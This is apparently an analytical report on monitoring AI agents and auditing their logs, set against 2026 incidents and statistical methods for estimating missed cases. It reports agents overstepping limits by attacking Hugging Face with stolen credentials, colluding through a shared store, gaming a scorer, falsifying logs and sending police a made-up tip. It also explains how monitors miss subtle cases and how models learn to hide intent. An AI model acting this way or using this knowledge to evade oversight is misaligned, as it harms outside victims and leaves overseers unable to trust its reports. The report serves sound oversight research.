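The replay is also a single case, and OpenAI's engineers already knew it well when they tested the system on it. An alert on the replay is good evidence that the system would detect a similar attack, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a different kind, just as an EEG detector that finds seizures in a familiar patient may miss them in a new one.

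The monitors' sensitivity hardly mattered in the actual attack, because the monitors were not running on the agents involved. Those agents were taking part in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the coverage of internal evaluations as a separate problem. The 99.9% that OpenAI had reported in March was a share of coding traffic, so it did not show how well evaluations were covered.

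A monitoring system detects a share of all unsafe sessions equal to its sensitivity multiplied by the share of unsafe sessions it monitors. Suppose that monitors cover 90% of a company's sessions, but the other 10% are security exercises and experiments that contain half of the unsafe sessions. A monitor with a sensitivity of 79.6% would then detect only about 40% of all unsafe sessions, despite covering 90% of traffic.

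Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring across its development process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the company relies on sandboxes to contain its models during research, then adds close monitoring to the alignment tests once staff start using a model for their work. The July attack began when a sandbox failed during research, which is a reason to run monitors at that stage as well.

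### How many cases reach a person

Any layer of a layered system can miss a real case, and later filters can discard a log that an earlier one flagged. GovAI's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are logs that researchers construct to contain the harmful actions of a misaligned AI, but not how often those logs went on to reach a human reviewer. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of either Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring.

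The next table starts with the same 100 unsafe sessions and shows how the losses add up when every stage performs fairly well. The rates are again assumptions, not OpenAI's results.

| Stage | Share of unsafe sessions passed on | Unsafe sessions remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probes and random 5% | 81% | 81 |
| Reviewer model | 90% | 73 |
| Investigative agent | 95% | 69 |
| Automated investigation | 95% | 66 |
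| Human responder recognises the case | 90% | 59 |

Each stage misses at most a fifth of what it receives, but the whole system misses 41%. A published figure of 90% for the reviewer alone would be accurate, but it would lead outsiders to think the system catches far more than it does.

The later stages have to discard logs because people could not keep up otherwise. In the same example, the reviewer reads 68,993 harmless sessions. At the 5% false-positive rate that Hall and Thompson used, it would flag about 3,450 of them, which would take a person nearly 290 hours to read at five minutes each. If the investigative agent dismisses 95% of these false alarms, about 170 remain, or 14 hours of reading. Under these assumptions, the agent would also dismiss about four real cases.

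GovAI recommends that companies publish the following:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

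GovAI wrote this critique before OpenAI published the October system, and the October results address some of its criticisms. A test on recorded incidents is harder than a comparison with employees' reports, and the replay gives a detection time for one attack. The 79.6% figure would address the main criticism only if it counts alerts that survived every automated stage. Even then, the alerts that human responders missed would have to be subtracted.

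*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) has since proposed that independent evaluators check such claims from inside the company, and it lists six for them to test. The first is that monitors run in all internal uses of a model, and the second is that they would detect an agent operating without authorization. A company could satisfy either of these and fail the other, as the July attack showed. The third claim is that the monitors can be trusted, which matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

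In November OpenAI agreed to a first round of embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors and lists monitoring systems among the things they will evaluate.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, not its monitors. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI decides which requests for further access to grant and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The public would learn little from an assessment of the monitors on the same terms, because many of the monitored agents are unreleased models.

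### Why OpenAI keeps its monitors out of training

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI does not take away points when a monitor flags an attempt, because the model could then raise its score either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

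The number of flags is the number of unsafe actions multiplied by the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a model takes 100 unsafe actions and the monitor, at 80% sensitivity, flags 80. The developer then trains the model against the monitor, and the number of flags falls to 40. The model may now take 50 unsafe actions with sensitivity unchanged, or it may still take 100 with sensitivity down to 40%. The developer cannot tell which from the number of flags, and in the second case the training has made the monitor less sensitive without making the model safer.

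OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

An AI developer who feeds a monitor's verdicts back into its agents changes the behavior that the monitor is supposed to detect. This doesn't happen in the EEG cases, because seizures don't become fainter when a detector finds them. A hospital can therefore use the same detector on its patients for years and retrain it on its mistakes.

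The risk is greatest for monitors that read the agent's reasoning, and much of the case for OpenAI's system depends on that reasoning. In March, the OpenAI researcher said that a monitor should see a model planning to evade it, which assumes that the model would write its plans down. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit, stating that reading a model's reasoning to learn its goals works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning. Probes and server records depend less on what the agent writes, but grading training runs with a probe would give the agent an incentive to avoid whatever the probe measures.

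In the same work, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a written rule against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, covert actions increased, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

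Monitoring also helps OpenAI measure how well its training has worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed test sets and adversarial audits, which are designed to provoke misbehaviour. If OpenAI also used the monitors' verdicts as grades in training, they would be a poor measure of that training, just as a teacher learns little from an exam whose questions the pupils have already practised.

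Keeping the monitors out of grading does not completely remove the pressure on the model to evade them. After the July incidents, OpenAI turned what its monitoring had found into new tests and retrained the model. That is much less direct than penalising each flagged attempt, and it would be hard to defend leaving a model unchanged after learning that it behaved dangerously. But OpenAI notes in its work on scheming that developers usually keep adjusting a model until they no longer see the unwanted behaviour. If they do this often enough and keep whichever version sets off the fewest alerts, they may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitors miss.

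## Two searches of agent logs after incidents

People who search logs after an incident already know roughly what happened, so they can look for traces of it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, outside investigators searched OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic searched its own test logs for break-ins that nobody had noticed. Language models did most of the reading in both cases.

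### The logs of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. This is impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Many aimed to trick the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

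This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report.

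The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

Suppose the average was 2 million tokens. At an ordinary reading speed of 300 tokens a minute, one person would need about 70 working years to read the whole collection. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could have read it in under seven minutes. METR thinks a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. It also believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors.

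### Which transcripts to read

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had collected these by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. The messages on the main board were entries in a software cache, and the agents began them with "zz" so they would appear at the top of the list. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the cache's name followed by those two letters, since almost any use of the board would leave this text in the agent's log. The search found 1,196 transcripts. Many were already in the earlier set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

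To find out how much activity was missing from a set of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that created each one. A message with no such action in the transcripts meant that some activity was missing.

When the investigators tried this on the 285 transcripts, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they traced only three of those to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

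The search worked far better with the larger set. The AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the remaining one. In several of the six cases, the author's transcript ended too early or had lost some activity when that agent's computer environment was reset.

METR concludes that the agents in the larger set wrote well over 95% of the messages and the transcripts record a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this fairly well. In it, 99 of 100 authors were in the larger set (95% confidence interval about 94.6% to almost 100%), and 93 of 100 actions were in the transcripts (86% to 97%). A separate estimate of the activity lost to resets was 3% to 4%.

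However, a random sample of messages mostly tests whether the transcripts cover the agents that wrote a lot. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files. If 100 agents had each written one message and all their transcripts were missing, a random sample of 100 messages would have had an 85% chance of including none of theirs. Counting messages instead of agents has the same problem as counting seizures instead of patients.

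The test also does not measure how well the search found agents that never used the main board. The investigators knew that some agents had communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on an outside service, and their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication. But most of the scanned transcripts were included because the agent had used the main board. Both the text search and the test of its coverage could therefore have missed an agent that communicated only by other routes, which is another form of verification bias.

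### Twelve sweeps through the transcripts

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, it searched the whole collection for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. It read one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at a time. For each window, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

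Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up their context and wrote reports. The investigators used the reports to choose which parts of the transcripts to read themselves. In spectrogram-guided review, which is also triage, the expert looks at the whole display. This search relied more on software, because a program also decided which of the first program's findings deserved attention.

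The estimate of 700 attackers comes from one of the sweeps. Another sweep looked for agents that tried to alert a human to what was going on. It found between three and six that briefly considered doing so, but none of them acted on the idea.

The number of cases the sweeps missed is unknown, because nobody had labelled the ExploitGym transcripts the way METR had labelled its own test logs. The totals also depend on how strictly the model interpreted the question. By one count, at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in falsifying their own logs. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and also included some other ways of deceiving the scorer.

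### Errors in the analysis

The AI agents made several mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain in the analysis.

The agents' work was difficult to check because they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. To read it all during the six days on site, each of the three investigators would have needed to cover more than 55 pages a day. The pages were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators also could not settle a doubtful point by glancing at the source, because a message or a few lines of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve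 sweeps.

With the screen, the investigators didn't have to read billions of tokens, but it produced more flags than they could check. Checking a single flag could require reconstructing hours of activity by several agents.

The agents' work was easier to trust when the question had a definite right answer. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators had the agents estimate the times from clues such as the output of a clock command. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the first test is weak evidence of accuracy in parts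 of a transcript where they are sparse.

No such answer key existed for judgments about what an agent intended.

### Reviewers that believed the agent

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as harmless diagnostics. The model's write-up did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first write-up might have been too severe because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, although that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

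This kind of error is worse than a random mistake because it is systematic. If every summary makes the conduct look a little more reasonable, reading more summaries doesn't correct the impression. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

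One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake. After the break-ins described in the first section, Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught them. The monitors missed the break-in in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor judged that no real harm was taking place.

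In July, Anthropic's staff described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this judgment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them. The search had found the right logs within days, but the company took another six weeks to reach this interpretation.

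In an experiment from the same assessment, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of the incident's tool calls one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been during the run. A monitor might therefore do better if it judged some of the evidence before reading the agent's explanation. It would still need the rest of the log to answer other questions, such as whether the agent had permission to use a password.

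### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic began its first review because of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It found such cases on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents.

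The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything. The logs had contained the evidence for months, and the search took about a day once someone knew what to look for.

However, the AI agent Anthropic used to search for affected transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering files for a separate METR investigation. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January.

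| Incident | When it happened | How Anthropic found it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by three Claude models | The earliest in April | Review of 141,006 runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Scan of transcripts that the first search had missed | About seven months |
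| False tip to police by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | In its own test logs, reportedly on 28 September | 72 days |

The fourth incident led to the search of 481 million transcripts mentioned in the first section. The search covered many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage looked for public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. In September Anthropic reported that the search had found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

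Like OpenAI's replay of the July attack, this result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident, because Anthropic designed the scan with these four in mind.

### Incidents without a forbidden connection

Internet access was a good marker for the break-ins because the tests were supposed to have none. When an agent is allowed to use the internet, the same marker also appears in harmless runs.

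Claude Haiku 4.5 had such permission when it sent the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the test, in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

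Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had treated it as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, 83 days after the submission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

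The scan of 481 million transcripts had finished at least 19 days before Anthropic found the tip. The scan was looking for incidents as serious as a break-in, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and the other cases it describes as significantly less severe, so the timing does not prove the scan failed. But an internet address would not have made this run stand out, because every run of the test involved a web page. To recognise the problem, a reviewer had to notice what the form was for and that the model had no information to give.

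On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on another set of cases, from tests in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

At that rate, reviewers don't need a special search method. Someone who read ten of the 43 logs at random would have had a 93% chance of opening at least one of the nine. In Anthropic's first review, by contrast, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six break-in runs.

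### Searching for events nobody has described

A search for a known pattern needs a marker that appears in nearly all the logs of interest and few of the others. The message board's address was one such marker, and internet access from a sealed test was another. With a good marker, a simple text search can cover hundreds of millions of logs, and investigators can test it on examples they already have. But the search will miss any event that lacks the marker, however serious the event is.

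The alternative is to ask a model to report anything that looks wrong. METR's investigators also tried this, asking an AI agent to search all the transcripts for interesting phenomena. Many of its claims did not hold up, though it found some real conflicts between agents. The search was a useful source of ideas, but people had to check each one.

False alarms make this approach hard to use on a large scale. If a model wrongly flagged one harmless log in 1,000, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms on the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage selected. One person could read those in 19 working weeks at five minutes each. On all 481 million transcripts, the model would raise 481,000 false alarms, which would take that person 20 years to read. Selecting logs by a marker first makes it practical to ask the open question, but only about logs that contain the marker.

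A vague question can also miss things that a precise one finds. One of METR's early sweeps looked for deception in general and missed that some agents had falsified entries in their logs. The investigators discovered the falsification only while following up other results from that sweep. They then wrote a sweep for falsified entries, which led them to at least 96 transcripts. Even this sweep missed several cases they already knew about.

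EEG readers rarely face this difficulty, because they have a written definition of a seizure before they open the record. AI developers add to their definitions as they discover new behaviour. Anthropic groups its October cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
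- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool

Anthropic can now search for each of these directly, as it could search for internet access after OpenAI's disclosure. The company describes them as the cases it has identified "to date".

Several of the discoveries in this section did not begin with a search for misconduct. Staff found the January break-in while assembling files for someone else. At OpenAI, agents misusing the software store overloaded it on 4 July, and the outage prompted a security investigation several days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reset the store on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the store again.

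After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A monitor could meet that standard by recognising the four categories and still miss a fifth category.

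## Estimating what a screen missed by reading unflagged logs

A developer who wants a monitor to replace human readers needs to know how many unsafe sessions it misses. The most direct check is to read a random sample of the logs the monitor did not flag. OpenAI does this with 5% of unflagged traffic, although its reviewer is a model. Lawyers call this check an elusion test, and some courts require it.

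### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents when the other side asks for them. A company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails, so its lawyers use search terms or software that learns from examples. They call the documents that the search doesn't pick out the null set. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the null set and calculate the elusion rate, the share of the sample that is relevant.

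ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the elusion test has become popular because, when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them to measure recall. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a 2018 case, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, in which the court required an elusion test of an ordinary keyword search and found the extra work reasonable.

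There is no official pass mark. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* noted in January 2021 that no recognised body had set standards for an acceptable result. Philip Favro, whom a federal court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence in a patent case, described the usual practice in a 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. According to Favro, lawyers typically read 1,000 to 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points. The two sides may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%.

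A benchmark of 2% would be worthless for rare events. The first section's example had a million agent sessions, 100 of them unsafe. A monitor that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.01% there and pass. Favro cites a similar warning from a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack that a low elusion rate can mislead because it measures only what a search missed, not what it found.

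In the patent case, one of the companies, Deal Genius, read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied this rate to all 662,502 documents in the null set and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. The search under test had just produced 54. The other company, O2COOL, then proposed one more search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search term.

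His order was sensible, but the sample was not faulty. It included only about one document in 250, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. Finding another 28 is also consistent with an estimate of 530 missed documents. The test's weakness was its imprecision, since two relevant documents in a sample of that size are compatible with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole null set.

Courts ask whether a search was reasonable and proportionate to the case, so they can accept one that misses documents. A developer who wants to stop reading logs has to show that the monitor misses very few unsafe sessions, which is harder.

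ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already judged. A reviewer may have wrongly rejected a document that the search found. AI developers should likewise sample the flagged logs a later model or a person dismissed.

### The rule of three

Often the sample contains no unsafe logs at all. Suppose that a share *p* of the unflagged logs is unsafe. The chance that one randomly chosen log is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

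(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three in statistics, if a reader finds no events in 3,000 unflagged logs, the share of all unflagged logs that contain one could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%.

In the million sessions, the monitor flagged 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and left the other 10 among 989,911 unflagged logs. If the developer reads a sample of 3,000 unflagged logs and finds no unsafe sessions, the rest could still contain about 990. The developer can therefore show only that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 8% (90 of a possible 1,080), although it is actually 90%. The next table gives the results for clean samples of other sizes, assuming each log takes five minutes to read.

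| Unflagged logs read, none unsafe | Upper limit on misses | Sensitivity proved | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 9,900 | 0.9% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 990 | 8% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 97 | 48% | 2,500 hours |
| 94,000 | 30 | 75% | 7,800 hours |

The bottom row would take one person nearly four years. (The rule of three gives 99,000 logs for that row. The exact number is slightly lower because the sample takes in almost a tenth of all the unflagged logs.)

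Even then, if the unflagged logs contained 10 misses, a sample of 94,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If readers found exactly one, the upper limit on misses would rise from 30 to nearly 50, and the sensitivity they could prove would fall to about 65%.

A small sample will usually contain no misses, whether or not the monitor is good. A sample of 3,000 sessions has a 97% chance of containing none of the 10 misses. If the monitor had missed 100 unsafe sessions, more than it caught, the sample would still contain none of them about three times in four.

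These limits assume that the readers recognise every unsafe log they open. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,240 misses instead of 990. Readers of long agent logs may well do worse, given how much context METR's investigators needed to interpret a few lines.

The same audit is easy when events are common. In the first section's example of 1,000 intensive care patients, the screen left 901 recordings unflagged, 10 of which contained seizures. An expert who read 300 of the 901 would find about three of those 10.

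### Reading more logs near the threshold

If a monitor's scores are informative, a log just below the threshold is more likely to be unsafe than one near zero, so a developer can find more misses by reading a larger share of the unflagged logs with high scores.

Suppose that 8 of the 10 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged sessions nearest the threshold. A reader who opens a random 10,000 of those sessions will find 1.6 misses on average and has an 83% chance of finding at least one. If the reader instead draws 10,000 from all the unflagged sessions, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%.

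Such a sample contains far more borderline logs than the collection does, so the developer has to weight the results. The estimated total number of misses is

*M* = Σ (*N*ₕ / *n*ₕ) × *x*ₕ.

The sum runs over the score bands. For each band *h*, *N*ₕ is the number of unflagged logs, *n*ₕ is the number people read, and *x*ₕ is the number of misses they found. The figures below assume that the developer reads 10,000 logs from each of two bands.

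| Score band | Unflagged logs | Logs read | Weight | True misses | Misses found on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest the threshold | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| All lower scores | 939,911 | 10,000 | 94 | 2 | 0.02 |

If the readers find two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10, which is the true number. About one time in 50, they will also find a miss with a low score, which adds 94 to the estimate. The estimates would average 10 over many repetitions, but any single one may be far off. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is about 15 sessions. A purely random sample of 20,000 logs would have a standard error of 22, so sampling by score is only moderately better for estimating the total, though it is far better for finding examples to learn from.

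The estimator fails if the developer reads nothing from the lower band, because that band then has no weight and its misses drop out of the total. This would matter most for a monitor that gives very low scores to logs it should flag, like the one that gave a score of 0 to an agent that had tampered with the computer's clock. Reading 10,000 logs from the lower band and finding nothing would help, but the band could still contain about 280 misses. The weights also have to come from a random draw within each band. If reviewers choose logs because they look interesting, nobody knows how many unread logs each one represents.

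### Planted events

A developer can plant unsafe sessions in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches, instead of searching for real misses. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from reading 94,000 unflagged logs. The test can also cover every stage of the system if the human responders don't know which sessions are planted.

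If planted events are easier to detect than real ones, the measured sensitivity can be far too high. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant violations and 20% of subtle ones, and real violations are evenly divided between the two. Its true sensitivity is 57.5%, but a developer who plants only blatant violations will measure 95%. Planting more of them will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Testing each kind separately is more informative, but the developer still has to guess how common each kind is in real use, and cannot plant a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

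Tests on live agents have another weakness, because the agent may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as one reason to doubt the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. Inserting a finished log avoids the problem, since the agent has already acted.

Developers can also use planted logs to estimate how reliable the human readers are. If a developer mixes 20 known unsafe logs into an elusion sample and the readers recognise 16, the 80% correction above applies to their results, with the same doubt about whether the planted logs resemble real ones.

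### Comparing two screens

METR also doubted Anthropic's assessment because it knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It concluded that there might be more. If a second search finds cases that the first missed, both may have missed others. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many.

A biologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population. For logs, let one screen find *n*₁ unsafe sessions and another find *n*₂, with *m* sessions found by both. If the screens are independent, the share of the second screen's finds that the first also found should equal the first screen's sensitivity:

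*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the monitor finds its 90 unsafe sessions and a probe of the agent's internal activity finds 60, of which the monitor also found 54. The estimated total is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100, which matches the true total, and the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 54 out of 60, or 90%. People have to read the logs flagged by both screens to confirm them. If the probe also has a false-positive rate of 1%, its flags add about 10,000 logs at most, roughly a ninth of the 94,000 in the elusion sample.

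The assumption that the two screens are independent is hard to meet. Suppose there are another 100 unsafe sessions that neither screen can recognise. The counts are still 90, 60 and 54, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200 and the monitor's sensitivity is 45%. The usual formula gives a standard error of less than three sessions with or without the extra 100, so the estimate looks precise even when it is half the true total.

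Two screens usually find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If two language models read the same written reasoning, the agent's excuse may mislead both. A better pair would use different evidence, such as a model that reads the log and a search of server records. Both would still miss an agent that left no trace in either source. A developer can treat the 96 different cases found in this example as a minimum, but the estimate of 100 depends on the two screens being independent.

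### Correcting a prevalence estimate

The first section's correction for estimating how common a behaviour is comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *q* be the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, *s* its sensitivity, *f* its false-positive rate and *p* the true share of unsafe sessions. The flags include a share *s* of the unsafe sessions and a share *f* of the harmless ones, so

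*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The correction for screening errors gave minus 12 unsafe sessions in the first section, but it works better for the coding sessions that Transluce studied. Transluce used a language model with a detailed rubric and found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset. Severe monitor evasion means that an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without permission. The table gives the corrected share under various assumed error rates.

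| Assumed false-positive rate | True share if sensitivity is 60% | True share if sensitivity is 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Another of Transluce's results suggests that the top row is closest to the truth. Among 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own coding agents, the model flagged 0.0% for severe monitor evasion after rounding, which means at most one session. Its false-positive rate on those sessions was therefore unlikely to be above about 0.13%. If its false-positive rate was similar on the public dataset, nearly all the flags there were real, and the true share was probably above 1.9% because the model would have missed some cases. However, the two collections come from different users, so the false-positive rates could differ.

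When events are very rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in *f* can shift the estimate by more than the true number of events. In the million sessions, an error of 0.01 percentage points shifts it by about 112 sessions, when the true total is 100. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% that accurately, the developer would need about 3.8 million logs that people had confirmed as harmless, almost four times the size of the whole collection.

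Even knowing *s* and *f* exactly would not be enough, because the number of false alarms varies by chance, typically by about 100 from one set of a million sessions to the next. The 95% range for the estimate would run from about −120 to 320 unsafe sessions.

Reading the flagged logs avoids both problems. The planted test gave an interval of 82% to 95% for the screen's sensitivity. Dividing the 90 confirmed cases by those limits gives between 95 and 109 unsafe sessions in total. This estimate takes about 840 hours of reading and is useful if the planted sessions resembled the real ones.

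### METR's proposal to check a developer's record

In October 2026 METR proposed testing whether a developer's record of misbehaviour understates the risk. The record contains what the developer's monitors caught and what its employees happened to notice, so a short record may mean either that the models behave well or that the monitors miss misbehaviour.

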